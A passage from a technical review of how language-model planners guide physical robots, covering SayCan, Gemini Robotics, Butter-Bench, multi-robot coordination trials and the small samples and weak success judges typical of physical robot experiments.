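The language model PaLM supplied the first, and a value function supplied the second. The value function was a network that used the camera image and was trained by reinforcement learning. The training reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward the network predicted was also a probability of success.

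Suppose a person says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, three of the scores might be:

| Skill | Useful next step | Would succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The language model alone would give the highest score to picking up a sponge, which the robot has not found yet. "Find a sponge" has the highest product, so the program selects it instead. The robot carries out that skill, the program adds it to the list of steps, and the scoring starts again. With the sponge now in view, picking it up is much more likely to succeed, so the program probably selects it next. This repeats until the program selects "done".

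Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. Three people judged whether each plan was correct and whether the robot achieved the task, and at least two had to agree. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, these figures fell to 81% and 60%, so the new surroundings affected the robot's ability to carry out plans much more than its ability to make them. For long tasks, 73% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 47% of the tasks in both kitchens. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks.

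Without the value function, only 67% of the plans were correct. The drop was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the can, for which correct plans fell from 64% to 18%. Results were worse without the language model. A policy trained on short commands completed none of the tasks when the researchers gave it the whole instruction directly.

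SayCan did not separately check whether a skill had worked. If the robot failed to grasp the sponge, the program still added "pick up the sponge" to the list of completed steps, and only the value functions for the next skill could reveal the failure.

### A planner above a vision-language-action model

Many current robots replace the fixed menu with a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. A planner can send a VLA any short instruction in ordinary words, although the robot may not be able to carry it out. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoid robots combine a planner with a VLA in this way.

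Google DeepMind tested the design in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is a model trained for "embodied reasoning", which *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines as linking objects and spatial concepts to the real world and using them to guide a robot. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the forecast, infer that a rain jacket is needed, and send the VLA an instruction to pack it. The VLA divides this instruction into movements that last a few seconds each, while the planner uses camera images to determine when to send the next one.

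The VLA can also write out its own short reasoning. In one run, a bottle fell from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left. The VLA switched to picking it up with the left hand, so some recoveries don't need the planner.

### What long tasks lose without the planner

Google DeepMind ran eight long tasks on two kinds of two-armed robot. The system often scored close to 80% for progress with the planner, while the vision-language-action model alone scored at most 44%. The researchers alternated between the systems on the same robot station, which reduces the chance that lighting or worn parts favoured one of them.

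Progress, like PARTNR's percent complete, includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. A robot that had to pack three ingredients for a mushroom risotto could leave one out and still score 75%.

The drop from 80% to 44% also measures more than planning. Three of the eight tasks called for a web search, which the planner could run, and two required the robot to remember an earlier arrangement of objects. The VLA is also a smaller model, built mainly to produce movements. A cleaner test kept the VLA and changed only the planner, comparing ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model:

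| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The better planner halved the failure rate without any change to the model that moved the robot. A planner did not help *PAIR*'s simulated household robots, but those robots failed nearly every time they tried to place an object. A planner seems to help most when the robot can already do most of the individual steps.

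### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released the next generation on 30 July 2026. Its planner, ER 2, builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and receives continuous video. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids "stop-and-think" pauses. But The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as slow and says they pause over moves a person makes without thinking.

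The planner also has to judge how far a task has progressed. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct one of five completion levels 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Its average error in finding the moment of an event was 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for tidying a shelf, but stopping a pour a second late could overfill a cup.

Robots still perform some movements less reliably than others. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates from Google DeepMind's own charts. The Apollo humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 44% of attempts to tie a trash bag. It picked up objects from a shelf in 76% of attempts, from a table in 68% and from the floor in 46%.

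If each attempt succeeds 46% of the time and the attempts are independent, a robot with one try at each of three objects on the floor would pick up all three about 10% of the time. With two tries at each object, it would pick up all three about 35% of the time. A planner that reliably detects a failed grasp and retries it could therefore more than triple the success rate without improving the grasp. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't break the object or push it out of reach.

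### Moving objects and repeated failures

*Enabling robots to follow abstract instructions and complete complex dynamic tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that had to interpret requests such as "make me a hot beverage" and pour a precise amount of water into a moving mug. A language model is too slow to correct a pour as it happens, so a faster layer of the system made these corrections. The published version, *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), calls the system ELLMER.

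ELLMER uses GPT-4 to process the request, and a program supplies the model with relevant material from a curated knowledge base. Feedback from a camera and a force sensor guides the robot's movements. The camera can follow the mug, and the force sensor can detect contact that is hard to see. HLA, the Overcooked agent from the trials with people, also separates slow reasoning from fast control.

In the pouring task, only the mug's position is unpredictable. A human partner can also make the plan out of date, for example by deciding to have juice instead. Feedback during the pour can't correct for that, so the planner has to detect the change.

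Neither layer can resolve some physical failures. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes a trash-collecting robot that could get stuck repeating the same failed action. When the program detected a failure, it called a remote operator, who used the robot to resolve the problem. The program then sent the language model a description of what had changed, and the robot continued by itself. In a real-world experiment, the robot made more progress with this help than without it. Because the operator contributed to this result, it doesn't measure the planner's performance alone.

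### Butter-Bench: delivering butter to a person

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is a physical test from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. It used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, so the test did not involve grasping. Existing software handled mapping, route planning and obstacle avoidance. The language model ran in a ReAct loop and could drive, turn, take photos, read the map, choose a destination and exchange messages with people.

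Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page with the same tools, and did not know the tasks or the layout in advance. These are the success rates for people and the three best models:

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
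| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 67% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 37% | 30% |

The gap between people and models is too large to be due to chance. The ranking of the models is less certain, because the top three succeeded in 12, 11 and 9 of their 30 attempts.

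The two tasks that involve the recipient are the most relevant to teamwork. No model detected that the person had moved. Across the six models tested, only 3 of 30 attempts to wait for a confirmation succeeded. In one attempt, Grok 4 announced the delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later. A robot that treats a handover as finished once it has done its own part would be a poor partner even if it moved perfectly.

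Claude Opus 4.1 is probably worse at route planning than its 60% result suggests. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the result to luck. They saw models choose points in a straight line towards the target, regardless of walls, but after repeated failures the robot sometimes drifted around a corner and ended up close enough to finish.

The embodied reasoning model ER 1.5 averaged 27%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40%. The difference is only four of 30 attempts, and Google DeepMind's test compared ER 1.5 with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But these results give no sign that training for robotics taught the model to wait for people.

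Mistakes were also more serious than in a simulator that rejects bad actions. In one case, a model moved its robot closer to some stairs to take a photo and warn people about them, and the robot drove off the edge. Specifying that the robot had wheels made the model avoid stairs, but nobody can list every such danger in a prompt.

Andon Labs does not appear to have published test results for 2026 models, so the 40% figure is about a year old. Newer models may well do better, particularly at reading maps and photos.

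### Robots that work together

*Heave-Ho* (November 2026) includes a more recent model and tests whole teams. Humanoid robots had to get through a narrow doorway and an L-shaped corridor in the real world. Three more tasks were simulated: handing a box down from a truck, carrying a long table with four robots, and positioning a sofa. Each method had ten trials per task.

The main planner was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small, fine-tuned model. It matched a human operator on the simulated tasks and came close on the physical ones. GPT-6 Astra used the same skills without fine-tuning and failed far more often. CoLLAMA and PARTNR's small planner had already shown in simulation that training on good examples can help a small model a lot.

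*Heave-Ho* also tested CHORUS, a learned policy that runs separately on each robot. CHORUS succeeded in six of ten box handovers and failed every trial of the other four tasks. It has no way to synchronise the robots, which matters more when they must work together throughout a task than during a brief handover. The result therefore shows that the robots needed a way to coordinate their timing, and a learned policy could include one.

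*Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* supports this with two physical robot arms that handed over objects and lifted a basket. After training by imitation alone, one arm sometimes let go before the other had a firm grip. Reinforcement learning on recorded data raised the success rate by 34%, and 50 practice runs on the real arms added another 10%. A planner that chooses a new skill every few seconds is much too slow to time the release of a gripper, so the lower layer is better suited to this task.

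Other projects have used language models to plan for teams of physical robots, but they don't establish how reliable the planning is. *CoPlanVLM* (2026) uses a commercially available model to turn one instruction into coordinated paths for two wheeled robots. In *IMR-LLM* (2026), three arms worked together to put parts on conveyor belts. An expert first spent about 15 minutes describing the scene by hand, and the researchers checked the resulting program in simulation before running it. That preparation might be acceptable in a factory where the same job repeats for months, but in a home someone might have to redo it whenever the furniture moved.

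### Company demonstrations

Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that different types of robot could now communicate and work together. The announcement showed the Apollo 2 humanoid collaborating with a two-armed Franka robot. This demonstrates that the collaboration can work, but neither this announcement nor the one by Hansen and Xu gives the number of attempts, the success rate, or a comparison with one robot doing the job alone, which would show whether the second robot saves time.

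In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found the same problem across robotics. Most demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips. One exception was an hour-long uncut video of a humanoid robot from the company Figure sorting packages. The robot was about 95% accurate but roughly four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people.

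They also argue that slowness matters less when a household robot works while its owner is out. But if a person has to wait for the robot to pass a plate, a slow robot slows the person down too.

### Small samples and missing comparisons

Physical trials require robot time and someone to reset the room, so they are usually small. *MAWAM* (2026), which tests learned policies on a single arm and a two-armed robot working together, is more careful than most. It ran each method 20 times on each of three physical tasks and reported 95% confidence intervals. By the same calculation, six successes in 10 trials give an interval of 31% to 83%, while 36 in 60 give 47% to 71%.

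Deciding whether a trial succeeded is also harder with physical robots than in a simulator, which has an exact record of every object's position. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 automatic judges that use images to decide whether a robot has completed a task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An unreliable judge can distort the measured success rate and make a robot stop too soon or repeat finished work.

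Some experiments with physical robots remove difficulties that such robots normally add. Rosser and Carmichael (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used GPT-4 to write programs for a four-legged robot that guided a person around a room. Printed markers stood in for objects such as the fridge, and the researchers generated all the programs before observers arrived to score them. If a program crashed, the researchers generated another, so the observers scored only programs that ran. The ratings therefore did not reflect most perception errors, or any planning delays or crashes.

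The study compared one GPT-4 agent with two teams of agents inside the same robot, in 63 runs. Adding a reviewer reduced crashes by 9 percentage points, or about two of 21 runs. The observers' overall ratings did not differ significantly.

Physical trials rarely include a search-based or hand-written planner, so they add little to the comparisons made in simulation. They also usually involve few human partners. RoCo's physical trials paired one arm with one person. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), five people each built a structure with a robot arm opposite them. The person and the robot each had a target that the other did not know. Two of the three conditions used the same GPT-5.4 nano planner and differed only in whether it received an estimate of the person's target.

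That isolates the value of inferring a partner's goal, which few physical trials try to do. But the trial had only five people, even fewer than CoELA's, which is enough only for a pilot.
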